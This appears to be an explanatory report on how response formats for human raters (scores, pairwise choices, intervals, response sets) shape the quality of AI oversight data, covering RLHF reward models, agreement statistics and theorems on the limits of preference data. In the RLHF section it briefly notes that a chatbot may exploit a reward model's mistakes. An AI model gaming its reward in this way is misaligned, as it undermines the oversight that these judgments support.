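# How response formats affect the quality of human oversight judgments

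## The response formats and how a judgment's quality is measured

Human oversight of an AI system depends on people, usually called raters or annotators, who judge the system's outputs, such as how helpful an answer is or whether it contains something harmful. Developers train models on these judgments, and evaluators use them to rank models or decide whether one is fit for release. Raters usually give a score, for example from 1 to 7, or pick the better of two answers, rather than writing free text. The response format is the form in which a rater must give a judgment, and this report examines whether the choice of format affects the quality of oversight.

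The response format could affect the quality of a judgment because a rater with one settled opinion will record different data depending on what the form allows, and only the data reach the training run or the audit report.

### The formats

A point rating is a single score for one output on a fixed scale. In an interval response, the rater gives a lower and an upper bound for the answer. In a distributional response, the rater assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probabilities add up to 100%. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two outputs, and some versions also allow a tie.

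Preference strength refines the pairwise choice by having the rater also report how much better the chosen output is. A response set contains every answer that the rater considers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, contrast this format with forced choice, where the rater must select exactly one option. For example, a rater who thinks that whether a comment is toxic depends on the cultural setting can tick both "yes" and "no" in a response set, but has to pick one of them under forced choice.

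Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a rental contract. Summary A is correct but long-winded. Summary B is shorter but leaves out the notice period. A rater scoring helpfulness from 1 to 7 thinks A deserves about a 5 and slightly prefers it to B. Here is that opinion in each format.

| Format | What the rater enters |
|---|---|
| Point rating | A: 5 |
| Interval response | A: between 4 and 6, with 90% confidence |
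| Distributional response | A: 5% on 3, 20% on 4, 50% on 5, 20% on 6, 5% on 7 |
| Pairwise choice | A is better than B |
| Preference strength | A is slightly better than B |
| Response set | A: 4, 5 and 6 are all reasonable |

The bare 5 looks the same as a 5 from a colleague who has no doubts. The pairwise choice doesn't record how good either summary is, so it would look the same if both were useless. It carries ordinal information, meaning the order of the outputs, and cannot by itself show how far apart they are. Scores are supposed to carry cardinal information, which includes the size of the differences. The interval and the response set happen to cover the same values here, but a rater gives an interval when unsure where the right answer lies and a response set when several answers seem defensible.

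Raters often use a rubric, a written set of criteria, which can accompany most of these formats. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which require one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which require a separate score for each dimension. Atomic rubrics divide quality into yes-or-no items, so the rater decides whether something is present, not how much of it there is.

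### Which formats people use now

Developers usually train chatbots on human judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mostly using pairwise choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting such data and reports that developers commonly train on rankings. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Raters often also report how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers then discard this information. Anthropic's early work on Claude, for instance, used an eight-point scale between two answers, with no option for a tie, and reduced the result to a binary label for training.

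*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, used a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Raters could not declare a tie, but some comparisons still ended in one because the average of three raters' scores rounded to zero. The team left those comparisons out of training.

Evaluation also relies mostly on comparisons. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts rank unlabeled work from humans and models side by side. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared two answers on five dimensions, using a five-point preference scale. On the public leaderboard Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous models. When the site was called LMArena, they could also call a tie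 or reject both answers. Single-output judgments remain mainly as thumbs up or down in chat products and as pass-or-fail items in rubrics.

Intervals and probabilities rarely appear as response formats in this literature. Lambert's alternatives to the pairwise choice are thumbs up or down, labels on individual words and written critiques.

### From judgments to reward models and verdicts

Choices become scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

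P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then d = 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) concludes more generally that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. The zero point is arbitrary, so a high score does not show that an output is acceptable. Arena uses the same model to turn votes into a ranking, according to its *FAQ*.

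A reward model is trained on human judgments to score outputs. Developers commonly build one by replacing a language model's last layer with a part that produces a single number. To train it on choices, they have it score the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt, then use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two scores into a probability of the rater's actual choice. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Over many comparisons, the scores of chosen answers rise relative to those of rejected ones. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior, because otherwise it may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

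Training on scores is more direct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the typical loss as the squared difference between the rater's score and the predicted one, so a prediction of 4.2 where the rater gave 5 gives a loss of 0.64. This reward model learns how high responses score as well as how they rank. It also learns how the raters use the scale, so if they never score above 5, it will learn that 5 is the maximum.

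An audit uses judgments to reach a verdict on a whole system. Raters judge a sample of outputs, and the auditor combines the ratings for each output, applies a cutoff and counts the outputs that meet it. If three of five raters call an output toxic and the cutoff is half, the output counts as toxic. If 80 of 1,000 outputs count as toxic, the estimated prevalence is 8%. With a cutoff of 70%, the output in the first example would not count as toxic, and Guerdan and colleagues point out that the choice of cutoff is a matter of policy. The response format affects the estimate too, because raters who find "yes" and "no" equally reasonable must pick one under forced choice, and how they pick changes the count. Auditors also use human ratings to check automated judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people.

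### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far judgments repeat, across raters or for the same rater at another time. The plainest measure is the share of cases in which two raters agree, but some agreement comes about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on professional tasks, humans and an automated grader marked each criterion as pass or fail and agreed 96.2% of the time. One side passed 69.1% of the criteria and the other 69.9%. Two graders passing criteria at random at those rates would both pass 48.3% of them and both fail 9.3%, so they would agree 57.6% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement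 above chance, which is 0.386 / 0.424, or 0.91.

Chance agreement depends on how many options there are and how evenly raters use them. It is 50% with two equally popular options and 14% with seven, so raw agreement rates from different formats are not comparable. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts, which would mean a kappa of only 0.42 if the experts had faced two equally popular options. GDPval also recorded ties, so the real figure would differ. The type of statistic sometimes changes with the format too. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small experiment on captions, measured agreement on scores with correlations and agreement on choices with observed and expected agreement rates.

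A weighted kappa measures agreement on graded answers and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on their preference scale, but they computed it after keeping only the three most similar annotations for each comparison and removing comparisons on which even those three differed widely. Agreement across all the original annotations would be lower.

Reliability over time gets less attention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past queries, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction and suggests that preference strength can help identify less reliable choices,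 but the "slightly better" group has only 29 comparisons, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Validity is how closely judgments track the property they are meant to measure. A format can produce reliable judgments that are not valid. Suppose two raters are asked to pick the correct answer in ten pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Both always pick the longer answer, so they agree on all ten pairs and would make the same choices next week. If the longer answer is correct in only five pairs, they are right half the time, which is no better than chance. Two other raters check the facts, are right 80% of the time, and make their errors independently. They agree on about 68% of pairs, a kappa of 0.36, but their judgments are much more accurate.

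According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), pairwise comparison tends to favor assertive or rhetorically striking responses, and raters who share that taste will agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't show that they judged well. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agreement in general in *JudgmentBench*, a study of lawyers judging AI-written legal work, and describe two better tests. Researchers can check judgments against an outside standard, such as known correct answers. Where none exists, they can produce outputs of deliberately different quality and see whether raters recover the intended order. If the supposedly weaker outputs are not actually weaker, though, sound judgments will look like mistakes.

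### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities and intervals can also be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a rater is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give an 80% chance of containing an error will contain one. Similarly, their 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Intervals that contain it less often show overprecision, which is common in forecasting experiments.

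Calibration alone is a weak standard. If half of all answers contain errors, a rater who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also captures how well a rater separates the cases. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The rater who always says "50%" scores 0.25. A calibrated rater who says "90%" for some answers and "10%" for the rest averages 0.09.

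The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that raters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Let q be the rater's belief and p the report. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the report affects only the last term, which is smallest at p = q. A rater who is 70% sure of an error expects 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. With the plain gap in place of the squared one, the same rater would expect 0.42 from the honest answer and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so a payment scheme built on it would reward exaggeration. For questions with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps over all of them.

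All of this requires a known outcome to compare the judgment with. Researchers can establish whether an answer contains a factual error, but they usually can't establish whether a summary deserves a 5 for helpfulness, so they have to use a stand-in such as the ratings of a larger panel.

### Information and time

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and a seven-point rating at most 2.8. Raters convey less than this because they do not use all the options equally. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall for automated judges. They had three language models score 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats and calculated how many equally used levels would produce as many ties as they observed. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to 7 to 12 such levels, since the judges put most of their scores on multiples of five.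 A scale from 1 to 5 was equivalent to three to four. With a plain accept or reject, the best responses to a prompt were tied in 77% to 78% of cases, so the choice of a winner was usually random. People may spread their scores differently, and extra levels help only if the distinctions behind them are valid.

The remaining standard is time. Yang and colleagues found that comparing took their lawyers less than half as much time as scoring with a rubric. But ten outputs need only ten gradings, while comparing every pair requires 45 comparisons. If one comparison takes half as long as one grading, the 45 comparisons take more than twice as long as the ten gradings, and comparing every pair is faster only for fewer than five outputs. Projects can skip many of the pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest. The time needed depends at least as much on the material as on the format.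 For the long professional documents in GDPval, a single comparison took experts over an hour on average.

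## Mathematical results on what ratings and comparisons reveal

A seven-point score can carry more bits than a choice between two outputs, but how precisely a judgment measures an output's quality also depends on how noisy the judgment is. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparison that can be used to calculate directly how much information a choice gives about quality.

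### Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, every output has a true quality, and a rater who looks at it perceives that quality plus a random error. The rater picks whichever output seems better. The most common version, known as Case V, assumes that the errors are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. Let Δ be the true quality of A minus that of B, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the perceived gap. Then

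P(A chosen over B) = Φ(Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Raters choose A 50% of the time if the outputs are equally good, 84% of the time if A is better by one σ, and 98% of the time if it is better by two. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve of nearly the same shape.

The randomness can also come from differences between annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive both models from annotators who are each consistent but have different biases, so judgments vary depending on which annotator gets the task.

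Either way, the noise makes it possible to recover the size of a gap from the choices. If 84% of choices go to A, the gap must be about one σ. Raters without noise would choose A every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better, so their choices would reveal only the order.

### What one choice is worth

Suppose another rater reports a numerical difference, such as "A is 1.3 points better", with the same noise σ. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. With many observations, the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. A numerical difference carries information 1/σ². A choice that goes to A with probability p carries

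(dp/dΔ)² / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap noticeably changes the choices. The denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. In Thurstone's model, dp/dΔ = φ(z)/σ, where z = Δ/σ and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Dividing by 1/σ² gives the information in a choice relative to a numerical difference:

relative information = φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

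At z = 0 this ratio is 0.159 / 0.25, or about 64% (exactly 2/π). At z = 2 it is 0.0029 / 0.0222, or about 13%.

| True gap | Choices that go to the better output | Information relative to a numerical difference | Choices needed to match 100 numerical differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1σ | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2σ | 98% | 13% | 763 |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

When two options differ greatly in quality, choices between them reveal little about the size of the gap, because raters nearly always choose the better one. Only the rare choices of the worse option distinguish a large gap from a very large one.

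For close pairs, choices reveal more than numerical differences only if the noise variance of the differences is more than π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the comparison noise, which means a standard deviation about 25% higher. For pairs two σ apart, the variance would have to be 7.6 times as high. If the rater scores A and B separately, the threshold for each score is lower because the errors in the two scores add up. One choice between close outputs then reveals more than a pair of scores once the noise variance of a single score exceeds 0.79 times that of the comparison noise.

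These figures concern the size of the gap. A single choice is just as good for finding the order, since a numerical difference with the same noise has the right sign exactly as often. When several raters judge the same pair, numerical differences do better than choices. With three raters and a gap of one σ, averaging their numerical differences gives the right order 95.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a majority vote.

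### Many outputs and a fixed budget

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that, although scores can be converted into an order and not the reverse, scoring is guaranteed to be at least as informative as comparing only if both formats are equally noisy. In most of their crowdsourcing tasks, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores.

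They then worked out which format gives the more accurate estimates when raters make n judgments about d items. Scoring spreads the judgments evenly over the items and comparison spreads them evenly over the pairs. The measure is the expected squared error per item in the worst case. For scores with noise variance s², it is

d × s² / n

For comparisons with noise variance σ², the error is d × σ² / n times a factor that depends only on how widely the items' true qualities vary relative to σ, where d is the number of items and n is the number of judgments. The error for ratings depends on d and n in the same way. A larger budget of judgments therefore reduces the error for both formats but doesn't change which one is more accurate, provided the budget is large enough for the formulas to apply.

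The theorem locates the boundary only roughly. If all true qualities lie within one σ of the average, the published bounds can guarantee that comparisons do better only when the noise variance of scores is over 10,000 times that of comparisons, and that scores do better only when it is less than 0.00002 times that of comparisons. The thresholds of 1.57 and 7.6 are far more useful, but they apply to a single pair judged many times. To choose a format, Shah and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from a few judgments in each format on items with known answers.

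Which pairs the raters compare matters too. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that comparing one item with all the others is about as efficient as comparing every pair. A chain, in which raters compare each item only with its neighbors, is much less efficient. With ten times as many items and the same number of comparisons, the total squared error grows about 100-fold in the first two designs and at least 1,000-fold in the chain. If no comparison links two groups of items, the data don't show how items in one group compare with items in the other.

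Reward models also have this limit, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). For example, if raters compare poems only with other poems, their choices give no direct evidence of how a poem's score should relate to the score of a piece of code. Most preference data for chatbots have the same gap between prompts, because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

### Trade-offs between prompts

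A developer choosing between two models may have to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the model the developer most prefers.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose two models are identical except that model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two possible developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. The comparisons would be the same whichever developer they were made for. An algorithm that uses only these comparisons must return the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't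 help, because the new ones would also be the same for both developers.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. On one prompt, Model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 100 to 0.4. If the medical flaw had been trivial and fixing it worth only 0.1, the comparison results would have been the same, but B would have been the right choice.

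Thurstone's model infers the size of an improvement from how often raters choose it, so a gap is large if raters rarely get it wrong. These frequencies measure how easily people see a difference, not how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters would almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and would also almost always prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

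The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often an algorithm will go wrong. It also matters only if no model the developer could train gives the better answer to both prompts. Such conflicts seem to arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during an ordinary training run, and the loss on 27% of them was higher at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

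### How much unlimited comparisons can lose

An algorithm that can't always find the best model might still come close. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats how close it comes as a separate question and measures this by distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable outcome's value to the value of the outcome reached. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while 2 means the result may be only half as good as the best.

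Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate distortion in the ideal case of unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining and a rule for choosing which one to use on each query. Training on human judgments changes only the rule. Because the model can't distinguish every kind of query, it has to apply the same strategy to many of them.

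Their smallest example has three queries, three strategies and a model that can't tell the queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. These values fit the example:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives a strategy two points for each first place and one for each second place. Standard RLHF ranks the strategies in the same order as the Borda count, so it selects A. Strategy C, which Zhao and colleagues call a compromise candidate, is the best overall but is never the best on any single query.

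A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, its total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice, yet every ranking would stay the same.

A general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training algorithm, as long as there are far more queries than the model can distinguish. For every such combination, there is a set of values for which the trained model is worse than the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

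A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Take 100 strategies and a model that treats all queries alike. Divide the queries into ten equal groups, each of which ranks a different strategy first. The algorithm sees the rankings and settles on some mix of strategies. At least one of the ten favorites must then get no more than 10% of the use. Suppose that this neglected strategy is worth 1 to the group that ranks it first, that the other strategies are worth almost nothing to that group, and that every strategy is worth about 0.01 to the other groups. These values are consistent with the rankings. Always using the neglected strategy would yield an average of

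0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

whereas the trained model gets at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The best model is 5.7 times as good. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it is about 51 times as good. These are worst cases, not forecasts, because an adversary chooses the values after seeing what the algorithm does. Nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has in this sense.

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, where a model rechecks its reasoning for mistakes, is a real example of the compromise candidate. It is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. For each of 50 problems, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had a language model choose between them in place of a human annotator. It usually chose the answer without backtracking, which fits their account, though human annotators might choose differently.

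Noise in people's choices can make comparisons more informative, but only if it takes the right form. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, repeated choices reveal how large a difference in value is. Zhao and colleagues also analyze a version in which the chance of choosing A is A's value divided by the sum of the two values. People then choose A 90% of the time whether the values are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.09 and 0.01, so their choices don't reveal that ten times as much is at stake in the first case. In this version, the worst-case loss grows in direct proportion to the number of strategies, partly because the theorem now lets some queries matter more than others overall.

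A few cardinal judgments can remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that uses cardinal queries to keep distortion below a fixed limit. The number of queries it needs is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would only quadruple it. They suggest that in practice raters could flag especially poor responses or say how strong a particular preference is.

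### Raters who disagree

In both theorems so far, a single set of values determines which model is best. When raters want different things, comparisons can fail even on a single prompt. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user assigns each answer their own value between 0 and 1 and makes one comparison according to the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is to find the answer with the highest average value across users.

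Their construction pits a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. Say that 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Users choose fairly consistently, so that someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A user in the large group, whose values differ by only 0.1, picks A's rival 62.2% of the time. Overall, A wins

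0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% = 50.1%

of its comparisons, which is practically a tie. The other answers tie with one another as well, so nothing in the data singles out A. But A's average value is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08. If there are many answers, an algorithm has little chance of picking A and will usually get an answer that is 2.5 times worse.

This happens because choice probabilities flatten out as preferences become stronger. The small group's preference is ten times as strong as the large group's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

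Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user and enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably users' choices follow their values. At β = 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At β = 5, the level in the example, it is 2.53, and at β = 10 it is 5.0. More consistent users thus make the worst case worse, since their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. Unlike the bound of Zhao and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of options.

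The training method determines how much is lost beyond this minimum. Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only that RLHF without a penalty for straying from the original model stays within a factor of 6.4 at β = 5. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains toward a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average, and achieves the lowest possible distortion in both settings. The same analysis applies to leaderboards such as Arena that fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. When β is large, the top-ranked model can, in the worst case, be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

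If each user chose between the same answers many times independently, the choices would reveal that user's values and the distortion would disappear. Knowing something about the users also helps. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that can give different answers to different groups. It achieves the best possible bound on distortion for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and its distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favorite. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, converting each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

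Anonymous choices also don't show why raters disagree. A 60–40 split could come from two camps with firm opposing views or from a population that barely has a preference. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), binary data can establish which way the population leans but is consistent with many such explanations. The paper cites earlier work in which responses with three options, or full rankings, were enough to identify the differences between raters.

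### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend ordinal data on the grounds that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to put them in the right order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 100. They call this requirement order consistency and claim that it suffices in settings such as sampling-based optimization, where the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

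The argument is sound for a single prompt with an agreed standard of quality. It doesn't conflict with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because choosing the best answer to one prompt doesn't require accepting a worse answer to another. In more than 12,000 experimental runs, Sun and colleagues had their reward models select the best of N generated answers to a prompt, using other reward models in place of human annotators. These experiments therefore tested selection but not trade-offs between prompts.

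Knowing the order of improvements is not enough when training has to make such trade-offs. In the medical example, if the value of 100 is replaced with 1 and each 0.2 with 0.8, all the improvements keep their order, even across prompts, but model B now has the higher total, 1.6 to 1. An algorithm that maximizes the average of these rewards will choose the wrong model.

The same problem can arise within a single prompt if the model's answers vary. Suppose a cautious way of answering always produces a mediocre answer (worth 2), while a bold way produces an excellent answer (worth 3) 90% of the time and a bad one (worth 0) 10% of the time. The bold way is better on average, at 2.7. If the bad answer is instead dangerous and worth −100, the order of the three answers stays the same, but the bold way averages −7.3.

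Standard RLHF is sensitive to the size of rewards even with two answers, because it balances reward against a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the penalty has weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over the other by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the original model gives both answers equal probability and λ is 1, a gap of 1 raises the better answer's probability to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

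Disagreement among raters undermines the argument in a more basic way, because Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true value and so there is a correct order to recover. In the example with the 20% minority, raters' choices rank all the answers equally even though one is worth 2.5 times as much on average. Even a reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would not favor that answer.

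Mistakes in how raters rank answers also matter. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more of these mistakes when two answers are close in value. If so, most mistakes do little harm. But a wrong dosage in a long medical answer may be both hard to spot and very harmful, and in such cases the reward model is most likely to get the ranking wrong where a mistake does the most harm.

### What the proofs assume about raters

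The case for cardinal data depends on whether raters can supply it. As a positive counterpart to their theorem, Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on what people would pay for an improvement always finds the preferred model, given enough data to cover all prompts and pairs of responses. The proof assumes that people report their true values, that every extra dollar is worth the same, and that there is only one set of preferences to satisfy, which they take to be the developer's. They then collected such judgments from several labelers, who stated amounts without paying them.

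Combining reports from several people requires a further assumption. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This removes differences in how people express their preferences in money, but it also removes real differences in how much they care. In the example from Gölz and colleagues, A is the best answer because of such a difference.

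Ordinary point ratings don't meet the requirements. On a scale from 1 to 7, correcting the medical answer can raise its score by at most 6 points, while a small style improvement that changes the score adds at least 1. Seven such improvements would outweigh the medical correction, although in the example they are together worth 1.4 units and the correction is worth 100. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't necessarily one-fifth as good as an answer rated 5 out of 5.

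Cardinal reports don't need to be precise, however. If a rater reports the values 100, 0.2 and 0.2 with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30, the reports will still favor the right model about 97% of the time. Bias is more damaging than this kind of noise. If raters consistently overvalue polished writing, averaging more of their reports won't correct the mistake, and neither will collecting more of their choices.

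The impossibility theorem of Whitfill and Slocum also covers only comparisons between answers to a single prompt. A developer could instead ask someone to choose between correcting the medical error and improving the style of both other answers. This pairwise choice would settle the question without any numbers. But the method is hard to scale because two models may differ on thousands of prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide which of two whole models they prefer.

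## Psychological experiments on rating scales and comparisons

Whether scores or comparisons are noisier depends on the people who give them. Psychologists and exam researchers have measured this in controlled studies, mostly by asking about things people can judge in seconds, such as single words, photographs of faces or a recent restaurant visit.

### Where rating errors come from

A rater who gives a score first forms an opinion and then turns it into a position on the scale. This second step introduces small errors even when the opinion is exact. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to mark given percentages, such as 33%, on a line running from 0 to 100%. Those who clicked on the line were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

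Opinions about quality have no correct position on a scale, so raters have to decide what each number means. Their habits in doing so are called response styles. Some raters avoid the extremes, others favor them, and some give high scores to nearly everything. Suppose a lenient rater would give three summaries 4, 5 and 6, while a strict one would give them 2, 3 and 4. They agree on the order, but if the strict rater scores only the best summary and the lenient rater scores only the middle one, the best gets a 4 and the middle one gets a 5.

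Researchers can correct for differences in how raters use a scale by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The correction works only if all raters saw outputs of similar quality, because a fair rater who received mostly poor ones would look strict.

Scores also depend on what else the rater has seen. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which treats a rating as a compromise:

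position on the scale = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Here R is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item seen to the best, F is the share of items that are worse, and w is a weight, often about one half. An answer exactly midway between the worst and the best has an R of 0.5. If w is one half and 80% of the other answers are worse, its position is 0.65, or 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. If only 20% are worse, its position is 0.35, or 3.1. The score differs by almost two points even though the answer and the range are the same.

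A rater's standard can also drift over time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were, on a scale from −4 to 4. They showed 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. In 37% of cases the same worker gave a different score the second time, and these changes averaged 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps. Drift could explain this, but so could workers remembering and repeating their answers after short gaps. Showing outputs in random order stops drift from favoring particular ones, but the drift still adds noise.

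Comparisons avoid much of this. A strict rater marks both outputs down by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change. If a rater's standard shifts during the day, it shifts for both outputs at once.

### How many points a scale needs

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used 11 scales of different lengths, in random order, and 129 repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

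| Points on the scale | Test–retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating of the place | How well the scale let people express their feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

Reliability was highest with seven to ten points. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than scales with six to ten points, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The third column shows the study's main check on validity, and none of its differences was statistically significant. The check was also weak, because the overall rating came from the same person in the same questionnaire, and someone who scores everything high will also give a high overall rating.

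Even the two-point scale performed well here, probably because the places respondents rated differed so much. A third of respondents rated theirs 25 or less out of 100 overall, and another third rated theirs above 80. A coarse scale can separate a terrible restaurant from an excellent one, but two competent chatbot answers may be much closer in quality.

In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) had 1,358 students each complete a personality questionnaire on one randomly assigned scale. Scales with two to five options gave less precise results than a six-option scale, but neither more options nor a continuous line improved precision further. Criterion validity, or how well the scores predict other measures, did not follow the same pattern. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms attributed the lack of improvement to a limit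 on what people can distinguish: "Having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates."

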